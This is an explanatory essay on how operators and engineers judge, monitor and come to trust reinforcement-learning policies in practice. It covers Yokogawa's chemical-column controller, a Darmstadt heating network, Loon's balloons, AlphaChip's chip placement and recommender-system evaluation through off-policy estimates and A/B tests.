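The learned controller uses the FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) algorithm. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it from an algorithm for training robots, according to a Yokogawa consultant in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). During training, the controller earns a reward for moving the process towards the desired state and a penalty for moving it away. Training takes only about 30 trials on a simulator. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the inventors, credits this to the knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into the algorithm.

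Short training makes it easy to send a policy back, and the team did so whenever the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. This requirement was demanding but needed no explanation software, because the engineers themselves judged whether they could make sense of what they saw. But such a rule can also discard a good strategy that nobody understands yet, which might have happened to Google's use of colder water in winter.

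*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021), a Japanese government document, describes how the developers trained a policy on simulator data, tested it on a year of records from the real column, and limited its output to the range that the equipment's safety specifications allow. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the reviewers used past data to check whether control was stable and what the policy did when problems occurred. With live data, they also checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions.

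During the six months of advisory mode, operators judged each recommendation from experience. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, there were about 17,000 chances to compare the policy's choice with a person's. The companies' announcements don't include the share of recommendations that operators accepted or their reasons for refusing the others, both of which would be very informative.

### Thirty-five days without a takeover

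From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy moved both valves by itself for 840 hours. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and that all product met its specification. The run ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance.

In an interview for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalled getting several phone calls during the run from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of, but they later became comfortable with it.

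Six months of recommendations did not prepare the staff for direct control, possibly for two reasons. The staff also said that a person cannot operate two valves at once, whereas FKDPP can. Operators who entered recommendations by hand may therefore never have seen the two valves move together as they did under direct control. They may also have refused the oddest recommendations. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the blind spot of advisory mode.

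There was also a reason to leave the controller on, because the demonstration would count as a success only if the column ran for at least 30 days entirely under AI control. Someone who took one of those calls on day 20 would have known that stopping the controller might mean failing the test. A count of takeovers does not include the times an operator wanted to step in but held back, so a trial should also record those requests.

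Even taken at face value, 35 days is a fairly short test. If the need for a takeover arose at random, at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance of seeing none in $T$ days would be

$$P(\text{none in } T \text{ days})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

For $T=35$, this chance is still 5% when $\lambda$ is about 0.086, or one takeover every 12 days. The run by itself therefore can't rule out a controller that needs help about once a fortnight. Sakura's report of more than four years of operation without model-related problems is much stronger evidence. The same calculation for four years gives one problem every 16 months, if the controller stayed the same.

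The control model that completed the 35-day run may not have stayed in use after the shutdown that ended it. Yokogawa (2023) announced that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's project account that includes staff interviews instead describes a new, more stable version that began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. If both statements concern that shutdown, they conflict. The difference matters to operators because they would have to judge a new version on its own record.

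The 40% steam saving in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement is relative to the steam that operators had previously needed to hold the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. It appears to be a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker than BCOOLER's daily alternation because equipment and feedstock can change between the two periods. According to the Yokogawa consultant, the customer calculated the related 40% cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

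The staff said they had no worries about the AI because they could stop it and go back to normal operation. For these two valves, that means manual control. Unlike the cooling plants' automatic rules, this fallback depends on people, who may be out of practice after four years. When the staff try a new model, they can also return to the current one. They said the current model keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like about 2%.

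### What the column's operators saw

Operators monitored and controlled the column through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's existing plant control system. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement also lists data-logging software that provided an operating screen and input device. The announcement lists "explainable operation" as a benefit of FKDPP but doesn't describe any explanation that an operator received. It cites two technical papers on the algorithm, from 2018 and April 2020. Both papers deal with simulated vinyl acetate plants and predate the butadiene project, which began in August 2020, so they cannot show what explanation, if any, the column's operators received.

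Asked about trust, Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the company reassured operators by keeping the existing interlocks and safety functions and by building the AI into the control system they already used. He did not mention explanations. Yokogawa also checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability, but these were not fully independent, because a Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager had served on the committee that wrote them.

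The ministries' document describes a separate project by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the developers wanted their system to indicate when the plant had moved outside the range of conditions it had trained on. That system learned from past records and did not use reinforcement learning, but the warning would be just as useful with a learned policy, because operators would know when past good performance was no longer much of a guide. The document's example list for the butadiene column has no such warning, although the real system may have had one.

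Yokogawa is now selling the technology more widely. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) reports that AI functions became a standard part of CENTUM on 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, operators follow the learned controller, which moves the valves, from their usual station, as they would a conventional control loop. The new version also includes software that estimates product quality from other measurements and shows how much each measurement contributed. Le Fil IA mentions no equivalent display for the controller.

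Apart from the sponsored Control Global article, these accounts are mostly Yokogawa's own announcements and interviews with its managers. The reports of phone calls are more believable because the company had good reason to leave them out of promotional material but included them.

### A heating network that did worse in reality

By contrast, Lademann and colleagues report that a policy which had done well in simulation failed on the heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory.

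The developers limited the policy's choices. The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a boiler. The policy can switch each of them off or run it at one of two fixed setpoints. It can also charge the storage tank, discharge it or leave it idle. That gives $3^4=81$ combinations, and the policy picks one every three minutes. The program blocks any choice that would stop a combined heat and power unit before it has run for three hours. These restrictions make operation steadier, but they may exclude the best solution.

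All 81 combinations fit on a single page, but an operator could still find the policy's behaviour strange. In simulation and in the factory, the policy kept the storage tank constantly in use, often switching between charging and discharging, and never ran the second combined heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues think this steadied the network by increasing the amount of heat it could absorb, but meant that the policy ignored changes in electricity prices.

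They argue that the problem of acceptance goes beyond explaining individual actions. There might be a good answer every time an operator asks why the tank is charging now, but none of those answers would explain why an expensive machine has stood idle for three days. To answer that, someone has to compare whole days of operation under the policy and under the old rules. The authors report no survey of operators, but in this case a suspicious one would have had a point:

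| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Factory, rules | Factory, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
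| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

Longer running times are better because frequent starts wear out the machines. The simulations covered 90 days and the factory tests three days, so I compare rewards per day. In simulation, the rules scored about −20 a day and the learned policy −15. In the factory, the rules scored −32 and the policy −99. The policy also cost 18% less than the rules in simulation but about 4% more in the factory. The factory tests were short and began from different temperatures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but I doubt these factors alone explain a threefold difference in reward.

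In a two-day check, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas had been within 6% and 5% of the measured ones. But a simulator can match total energy use and still get the timing of heat flows wrong, and the supply temperature depends on that timing. Calibration, which adjusts the simulator's parameters to fit real data, had also left several of them at the edge of their permitted ranges. This suggests that the model or the measurements were wrong somewhere.

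The operator could not rely on the fallback to catch the shortfall, because it responds to the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank, while the production target of 70 °C applies to the top. Water at the top can be several degrees too cold while the middle stays well within its range, so the operator would need a separate alarm for the temperature at the top.

Engineers could have spotted the idle unit in a review before deployment, because it was already idle in simulation. Under the butadiene team's rule, they might then have sent the policy back to training, although the good simulated results would have made it tempting to continue. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides results for the learned controller, a model-predictive controller and a market-based alternative, so other researchers can examine the runs.

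### Loon's balloons

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. Its balloons could only rise or sink, so they steered by moving to a height where the wind was favourable. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how the company replaced its conventional controller, StationSeeker, with a policy trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build StationSeeker.

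Loon's handover relied on flying the two controllers under similar conditions. In July 2019, one balloon with the learned controller and one with StationSeeker flew near each other over Peru, with a safety layer around the learned network. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to a device on the ground throughout the test. A longer experiment followed at a Pacific site where StationSeeker was known to perform very well. Over 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept a group of balloons within 50 km of a fixed point more often than StationSeeker did, and it used less power.

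The engineers worked out the learned controller's strategy from flight paths and power use. StationSeeker headed quickly for the target, often overshot it and had to turn back, tracing figures of eight. The learned controller approached more slowly and less often, and mostly steered to stay within the permitted area. Candido suggests that this saved power for larger manoeuvres when a balloon drifted out of range. In Peru, he and a colleague had also watched the learned controller tack smoothly through a very local wind pattern, which helped convince them that it worked.

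This description would help a supervisor avoid mistaking a slow return for a fault. But Candido describes only what the controller did, not why it moved the balloon that way. The controller might have learned to approach slowly because this saved power, or because fast approaches were risky in the simulated winds. Its behaviour in unfamiliar winds could depend on which explanation is right. Engineers could have tried to find out by giving a simulated balloon plenty of power and checking whether it approached any faster.

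Unlike the Darmstadt policy, Loon's policy kept its advantage outside the simulator. The Pacific test also lasted far longer than Darmstadt's three days, and the engineers could compare many flights. Loon then moved the learned controller into normal operations, and Candido reports that almost every measure improved.

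## Checking finished layouts in chip placement

Chip designers can measure, edit or reject the layout their policy produces before manufacture, whereas Loon's engineers had to judge their policy by flying it. Designers therefore don't need to predict the policy's next action or take over quickly. The hard part is deciding whether a layout is good enough, since a fault that reaches the finished chip is extremely expensive.

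### How AlphaChip builds a layout

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks. A block contains up to a few hundred *macros*, which are large components such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement fixes the macros' positions, and the cells and wires then have to fit around them. Google's AlphaChip does this with reinforcement learning. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describe the steps:

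1. The program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and columns on average.
2. The policy places the macros one at a time, largest first. It gives each grid square a probability, and the program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or pack the area too densely.
3. After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters, treating the connections as springs that pull components together.
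4. The program scores the finished layout. Every earlier step earns a reward of zero.

The score is a proxy for the quality of the eventual chip. The reward is the negative of this *proxy cost*:

$$R=-\bigl(\text{wirelength}+\lambda\cdot\text{congestion}+\gamma\cdot\text{density}\bigr)$$

The team set both weights, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, to 0.01. Congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be in the busiest tenth of the grid squares, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected pins and adding its width to its height. For pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The real wire will be longer if it has to go around a macro.

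A commercial design tool gives much better measurements, but it takes up to 72 hours per layout, and the policy needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations in a row would take 82 years.

The commercial tool therefore runs at the end, placing the standard cells and reporting wirelength, area, power, congestion and timing. Engineers judge timing by *negative slack*, the amount by which a signal arrives too late. Worst negative slack is the largest of these amounts, and total negative slack is their sum. In Google's process, a layout was unusable if its worst negative slack was well above 150 picoseconds or its congestion was over 1%.

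Both AlphaChip's layouts and the human ones stayed within those limits on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. AlphaChip's layouts had smaller worst slack than the human ones on all five blocks, but larger total slack on three. AlphaChip took under six hours per block, whereas the human team worked for months.

### What won the engineers' trust

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google also adopted seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. These figures count only accepted layouts, so they can't show how often engineers rejected one.

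Goldie and colleagues write in a footnote that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. They consider this caution reasonable, because the team's job was to deliver reliable chips without unnecessary risks.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview about their new chip-design company, Goldie and Mirhoseini said they first showed the TPU team good results on the rectangle measure of wirelength, which academic papers commonly report. The engineers were rather angry, because they cared about the length of the real wires, congestion, timing, power and area. The two groups then developed the proxy together, and a member of the TPU team wrote the fast congestion estimate. The researchers used the commercial tool to show that better proxy scores led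 to better results on the metrics the engineers wanted. They brought new data every week for about two years.

Each block had an owner, who had usually made a layout too and would be blamed if anything went wrong. Choosing AlphaChip's layout meant taking responsibility for an unfamiliar design, with macros in curves and rings rather than the neat lines human designers tend to use. In Innovators Under 35's *Anna Goldie* (2021), Goldie recalls the designers asking, "What if it goes wrong?" The manufactured chip worked, which Mirhoseini considers a major milestone.

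Goldie says that an owner would choose a layout only if it was better on every metric. This is probably imprecise, because on each of the five blocks in the 2021 paper, AlphaChip's layout was worse than the human one on at least one measure, although some of the differences were tiny.

A blind comparison in May 2020 provided stronger evidence. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked layouts by their final metrics without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If two methods were equally good, they would split 17 untied blocks at least as unevenly as 13 to 4 about one time in 20. AlphaChip's layouts also came first more often than layouts by human experts. Goldie and colleagues say that standard licences forbid public comparisons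 with the commercial tools, so outsiders have only this summary.

These accounts include few explanations of the policy's placements. The 2021 paper observes that the policy tends to put macros on the same data path close together and leaves room for the standard cells. It hypothesizes that the network places these macros similarly because it represents them similarly. The engineers may have asked for reasons in meetings that nobody has described. Still, a block owner could confirm that a ring of macros shortened the wires without knowing how the policy arrived at that arrangement.

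### The dispute over performance

Researchers outside Google disagreed about whether AlphaChip was better than existing methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues of the University of California, San Diego, published a first assessment in 2023 and a peer-reviewed sequel, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in 2025. Cheng and Kahng had helped develop RePlAce, which Google reported outperforming in its paper, so both sides had a stake in the result.

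The first assessment favoured human designers and *simulated annealing*, an older method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the improvements. Goldie and colleagues replied that it had not tested their method properly. Their main objection was that the San Diego team had not *pre-trained* the policy, or let it practise on other blocks first. On the open-source Ariane processor, a policy without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in 6. They also said the team had used 26 data-collecting processes instead of 512 and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies.

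Cheng and colleagues answered that Google's public code did not include pre-training scripts, and that its documentation described training from scratch as giving comparable or better results. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the code always supported pre-training, since pre-training only requires running the code on several examples.

The updated assessment addressed most of the objections. It used the model that Google had released in 2024, which was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. It also used 256 data-collecting processes, twice the suggested training, and designs in 7-nanometre technology. Pre-training helped. On one large design, the pre-trained policy produced a layout where training from scratch had failed. But pre-training did not reverse the overall result. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine combinations of design and technology, and human layouts were better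 on the final metrics in five of the six cases with large designs. The pre-trained policy had less total negative slack than annealing in more than half of the nine combinations.

One of the designs, a four-core processor in 45-nanometre technology, shows how badly the proxy can mislead. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
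| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

An engineer who saw only the proxy costs would have picked the annealing layout, which had the best proxy cost but the worst timing. The human layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost.

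One design could be a fluke, so Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and by each final metric. They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

when there are no ties. Here $C$ is the number of pairs of layouts that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The value was 0.40 for routed wire and 0.09 for total negative slack. The chance that the layout with the lower proxy cost is also the better one is $(1+\tau)/2$, or 70% for wire and about 55% for timing, which is little better than tossing a coin.

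All 30 layouts had fairly low proxy costs. Goldie and colleagues had criticised the first assessment for a similar restriction that excluded most of the assessment's own results. Their criticism is reasonable, because a proxy that can't pick the best of several good layouts may still be good at ruling out bad ones. But a block owner has to choose among good layouts.

One approach is to give the owner several candidates. *DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that earns a bonus for layouts that differ from those it has already found, but only if their estimated wirelength is close to the best so far. The commercial tool could then measure a varied shortlist. The evidence that this helps comes mainly from estimated congestion, which is itself a proxy, so it doesn't yet show that engineers would end up with better chips.

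Results also vary between runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, the proxy cost ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, but total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Even with identical settings on the same machine, training could succeed in one run and fail in another. One good layout is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, and engineers need to measure each layout they intend to use.

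Google's adoption of AlphaChip is consistent with the San Diego results. Google's engineers chose a layout for each block separately and could keep their own whenever it was better. Adoption suggests that AlphaChip often produced the best available layout for a Google block, but it doesn't establish that the method generally beats its rivals. The San Diego tests address that broader question more directly, although they used public designs and a model that had been trained on Google's designs. Nobody outside Google can repeat the TPU comparisons, because the blocks are secret.

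The dispute hardly matters to a block owner, who can use the commercial tool to measure the available layouts. It matters more to a company deciding whether to invest in the method. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the pre-trained policy used about 21,500 processor-hours on the four-core design, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial tool.

### Preferences that the proxy omits

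Experienced designers also follow rules that the proxy cost leaves out. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), from Nanjing University and Huawei, turned four of these rules into costs in *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-based Macro Placement*.

| What experts prefer | Why | How the program scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Macros that exchange a lot of data sit close together | Signals arrive sooner | Distance between macros, weighted by data flow |
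| Similar, connected macros form groups | Less wasted space, simpler power and clock wiring | Area of the rectangle around each group |
| Macros sit near the edge of the block | The middle stays free for cells and wires | Distance to the nearest edges |
| Areas around input and output ports stay clear | Signals need room for amplifying circuits and wires | Area of macros overlapping the reserved zones |

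The rule about placing macros at the edges shows why rectangles are a poor guide to wire length. If a macro sits between two nearby cells, the estimated wire is short but the real one has to go around. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* that macros in the middle can split the free space into separate regions and scatter connected cells among them. AlphaChip's rings of macros partly follow the rule because they leave the middle open, but their curves depart from the usual neat alignment.

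Gao and colleagues also imitated how experts revise a layout after seeing timing results. On one standard set of designs, their method reduced total negative slack by an average of 33% compared with the next-best method. A designer who disagrees with how the method treats edges can change the weight given to them and retrain.

Designers value regularity, which includes avoiding awkward notches and unusable gaps, but they struggle to define it in a formula. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), also from Nanjing University and Huawei, therefore learned the reward from finished expert layouts.

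They treat each expert layout as if someone had placed its macros one by one. At every step, they pair the expert's position for a macro with a random legal position, and train a reward network to score the expert's choice higher. Leaving out a term that keeps the scores small, the training maximises the average of

$$\log\sigma\bigl(r(s,a_{\text{expert}})-r(s,a_{\text{random}})\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

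where $r$ is the learned reward and $s$ is the partly finished layout. If the expert's position scores 2 points higher, $\sigma$ is 0.88, meaning that the network gives an 88% chance to the expert's position being the preferred one. The policy then trains on this reward instead of on wirelength. A second version learns from whole sequences of expert placements without the random alternatives.

This lets designers correct a policy without needing an explanation of its choices or writing a formula. A designer who dislikes a layout could move the macros and add the corrected version to the training examples. Chen and colleagues did not test repeated corrections of this kind, and learned only from a fixed set of 50 layouts made with an expert's help. The learned reward is also a neural network, so designers can't look up how much weight it gives to edges, as they could with Gao and colleagues'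 costs. A reward that favours familiar layouts might also discourage useful surprises like AlphaChip's curves.

On a version of Ariane from the training examples, a policy trained on wirelength used 6% less wire than the expert layout but had 36% more total negative slack. A policy trained on the reward learned from whole sequences had 11% more total negative slack than the expert layout.

The reward network transferred less reliably to new designs. Chen and colleagues checked how often it ranked the expert's position above a set of random ones. The version that learned from pairs did so 99–100% of the time on the designs it had learned from, but only 9% of the time on a very different one, the same as a random model. Yet the policy trained with it still had much less total negative slack on that design than the wirelength policy, so agreement with experts, like proxy cost, did not reliably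 predict the quality of the finished layout.

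## Metrics and experiments in recommender systems

Unlike chip designers, engineers who run a recommender system learn how good the policy's recommendation was only after someone has seen it, and they don't have time to check each one. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). If a person needed five seconds to judge each answer, Kuaishou would need two million reviewers working at once.

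Engineers monitor a recommender using metrics averaged over many users. To intervene, they change the reward, filter what the policy may show, or move users back to an earlier version.

### From viewing history to reward

In a recommender, the state is the information the system has about a user, mainly what the user has watched and done. The action is the item or set of items to show. The reward measures the user's response, for example in minutes watched. It is a proxy, like the proxy cost in chip placement.

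Engineers at YouTube and Facebook documented two past deployments unusually well. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the platform that Facebook used to train policies for sending notifications. A more recent system, Kuaishou's OneRec, handled about a quarter of the requests in the company's main apps in 2025.

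| System | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Past videos and responses, device, time | Nominate a video, out of millions | Clicks and viewing, added up over 4–10 hours |
| Facebook notifications | Features of the person and the notification | Send or drop | Later activity, minus a penalty for sending |
| Kuaishou's OneRec | User profile and viewing history | Choose a video | A neural network's estimate of the user's preference |

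YouTube's policy was one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate ranking model chose among the nominations. As in the cooling plants, an engineer who saw a bad result first had to find out which layer had produced it. The reward also covered only a few hours, so it would not have reflected a harm that built up over weeks.

A page of recommendations makes the choice much larger. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to pick ten videos from a million. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduced SlateQ, a method for choosing whole pages, and tested it live on YouTube's homepage. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) summarises its main assumptions: the user picks one item, and both the reward and the user's next state depend only on that item. If picking nothing is worth zero, the value of page $A$ for a user in state $s$ is then

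$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,Q(s,i)$$

where $P$ is the chance that the user picks item $i$ and $Q(s,i)$ is the long-term value if that happens. Suppose one video has a 30% chance and a value of 5, and another has a 10% chance and a value of 20. They contribute 1.5 and 2, so the video that fewer people would pick is worth more to the page. The assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but it rules out any effect of videos that a user saw and did not pick.

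Facebook's policy had only two actions. It compared their values and sent a notification if

$$\sigma\bigl(Q(\text{send})-Q(\text{drop})\bigr)\ge\text{threshold}$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A separate feedback controller kept adjusting the threshold so that the policy sent about the same share of notifications as the previous system. This limited sudden changes, but it also means that a chart of total notifications could stay flat while the policy sent them to quite different people.

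### Estimating a new policy's value from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. Each record holds the user's situation $x_i$, the item $a_i$ that the old policy showed, and the reward $r_i$ that followed. The simplest correct method is *importance weighting*. With $\beta$ for the old policy's probability of showing an item and $\pi$ for the new policy's, the estimate is

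$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

If the new policy would show an item twice as often as the old policy in the same situation, the record counts twice. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are accurate and the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new one might.

Here is an invented log of three recommendations to three users:

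| Video | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Minutes watched | Weight × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery lesson | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Football highlights | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Folk song | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 6 | 60 |

The users watched for 4 minutes on average. The estimate for the new policy is 65/3, or 21.7 minutes, although nobody watched anything for more than 6 minutes. If the third user had skipped the song, the estimate would have been 1.7 minutes.

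More records would help, but the estimate converges slowly when some actions are rare in the log. Suppose that, for one kind of user, the old policy shows an item with probability $\beta = 0.001$ and the new policy shows it with probability $\pi = 0.1$, so the weight $\pi/\beta$ is 100. A log of 1,000 recommendations to such users has about a 37% chance of not containing the item, and the estimate then leaves out a tenth of what the new policy would do. If the item appears once, one person's reaction counts a hundred times. An action with reward $r$ adds $\pi^2r^2/\beta$ to the average squared term in the estimate, so this contribution becomes ten times larger if the action is ten times rarer in the log.

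Sequences are worse, because the weights multiply:

$$w_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the sequence gets a weight of 2^10, or 1,024. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies ratios in this way to train a recommender on whole sessions. YouTube's engineers also used weights for training, but they kept only the ratio for the current choice, accepting a small bias for more stability.

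Engineers can also cap the weights. With a cap of 2, the estimate in the example falls from 21.7 minutes to 5.7. The cap biases the estimate because it undercounts the items that the new policy favours most. YouTube's cap was about 20. When Chen and colleagues raised it to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, and they suggest that the policy may have learned too much from a few lucky recommendations. Another remedy is to divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 65/12, or 5.4 minutes.

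A *doubly robust* estimate adds a model $\hat r$ that predicts rewards, and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If the model had predicted 5 minutes for the folk song, the third record's weighted correction would be 10 × (6 − 5) = 10, whereas the simple method added 60. The bias tends to be low if either the probabilities or the reward model is accurate. Facebook's platform ran several such methods automatically. On one real dataset, they estimated the new policy's total reward at about 1.5 to 1.8 times the logged system's. The platform also estimated each metric separately, so an engineer could check before launch whether any metric was likely to fall even if the total rose.

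All of this depends on knowing the old probabilities. Facebook's product teams logged them when they served each action. YouTube could not, because its logs came from many recommenders, some outside the team's control. Its engineers instead trained a network to estimate the combined probabilities. Kuaishou could not obtain them from its older system either. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), its engineers substituted the new model's current probability, which makes every ratio 1 and so corrects nothing.

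The old policy must also recommend enough different items. YouTube's engineers sampled from the policy's most probable candidates, because purely random recommendations could have been inappropriate. In one experiment, they showed these more varied recommendations to 5% of users and trained a model partly on the results. Viewing time for that group rose by 0.07%.

### A/B tests and guardrail metrics

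An estimate from old records can keep a poor policy from reaching users, but the main evidence comes from an *A/B test*, in which a company randomly assigns users to the current system or a new one. Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of its traffic before extending it to about 25%. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day test of a later Kuaishou system, with 5% of traffic in each group.

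Kuaishou's engineers treat a change of 0.1% in the time people spend in the app as statistically significant. The size of the groups makes this plausible. Its two main feeds have 400 million daily users, so 5% is about 20 million people. If the standard deviation of their time in the app equals the average, two groups of that size would typically differ by chance by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000}+\frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000}}\approx0.03\%$$

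But rare harm barely changes such an average. If a new policy made one user in 10,000 quit, average time in the app would fall by about 0.01%, a drop too small to notice.

A *guardrail metric* is one that a team is not trying to raise but will not allow to fall too far. OneRec's first test shows why such metrics matter. A version that used only the generating model left time in the main app almost unchanged (+0.01%), and the OneRec team described it as matching the old system. But likes fell by 2.0% and follows by 2.9%. A second version, in which a reward model chose among the generated videos, raised time in the app by 0.54% and improved every other metric the team reported.

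The next OneRec used a simpler reward. It compared how long a user watched a video with how long the same user had watched others of similar length. A result in the top quarter earned +1, an explicit dislike earned −1, and everything else earned 0. Kuaishou tried this reward with two sets of training records:

| Metric, main app | Older system's records only | With OneRec's own records |
|---|---|---|
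| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

Comments fell in the first column and rose in the second, although both use the same reward, which doesn't include comments. An engineer reading the reward might have predicted the fall, but the same prediction would have been wrong for the second column. Even when a reward fits in three lines, an engineer can't tell from it how the policy will affect metrics outside it, so someone has to measure them.

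The table also shows a weakness of small tests. In an ordinary A/B test, nearly all the training data comes from the old system, so the new policy has little chance to learn from its own choices. Facebook's notification policy performed about the same as the old system at first, then did better as it was retrained daily on its own results. An engineer who stopped the test in the first few days would have rejected a good policy.

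Teams should also decide in advance which metric will determine whether a change is an improvement, because with enough metrics almost any change can look good. When Chen and colleagues introduced importance weights at YouTube, viewing time did not change significantly but people watched 0.53% more videos, which the researchers took as a sign of greater enjoyment. Their next change, which adapted training to pages with several videos, raised viewing time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%. They counted that as an improvement too, and both interpretations may be right.

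*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these gains do not simply add up, because each improvement became the baseline for the next test. A company could measure the combined effect by keeping a *held-back group* on an older version for months.

Rolling back a failed test is easy while the older system is still running. When OneRec had a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, the older system was still serving the rest and training on it. If operators stopped training the old model after a full launch, it would have no data on recent videos, so restoring it could make recommendations worse for a while.

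### Correcting what a policy has learned

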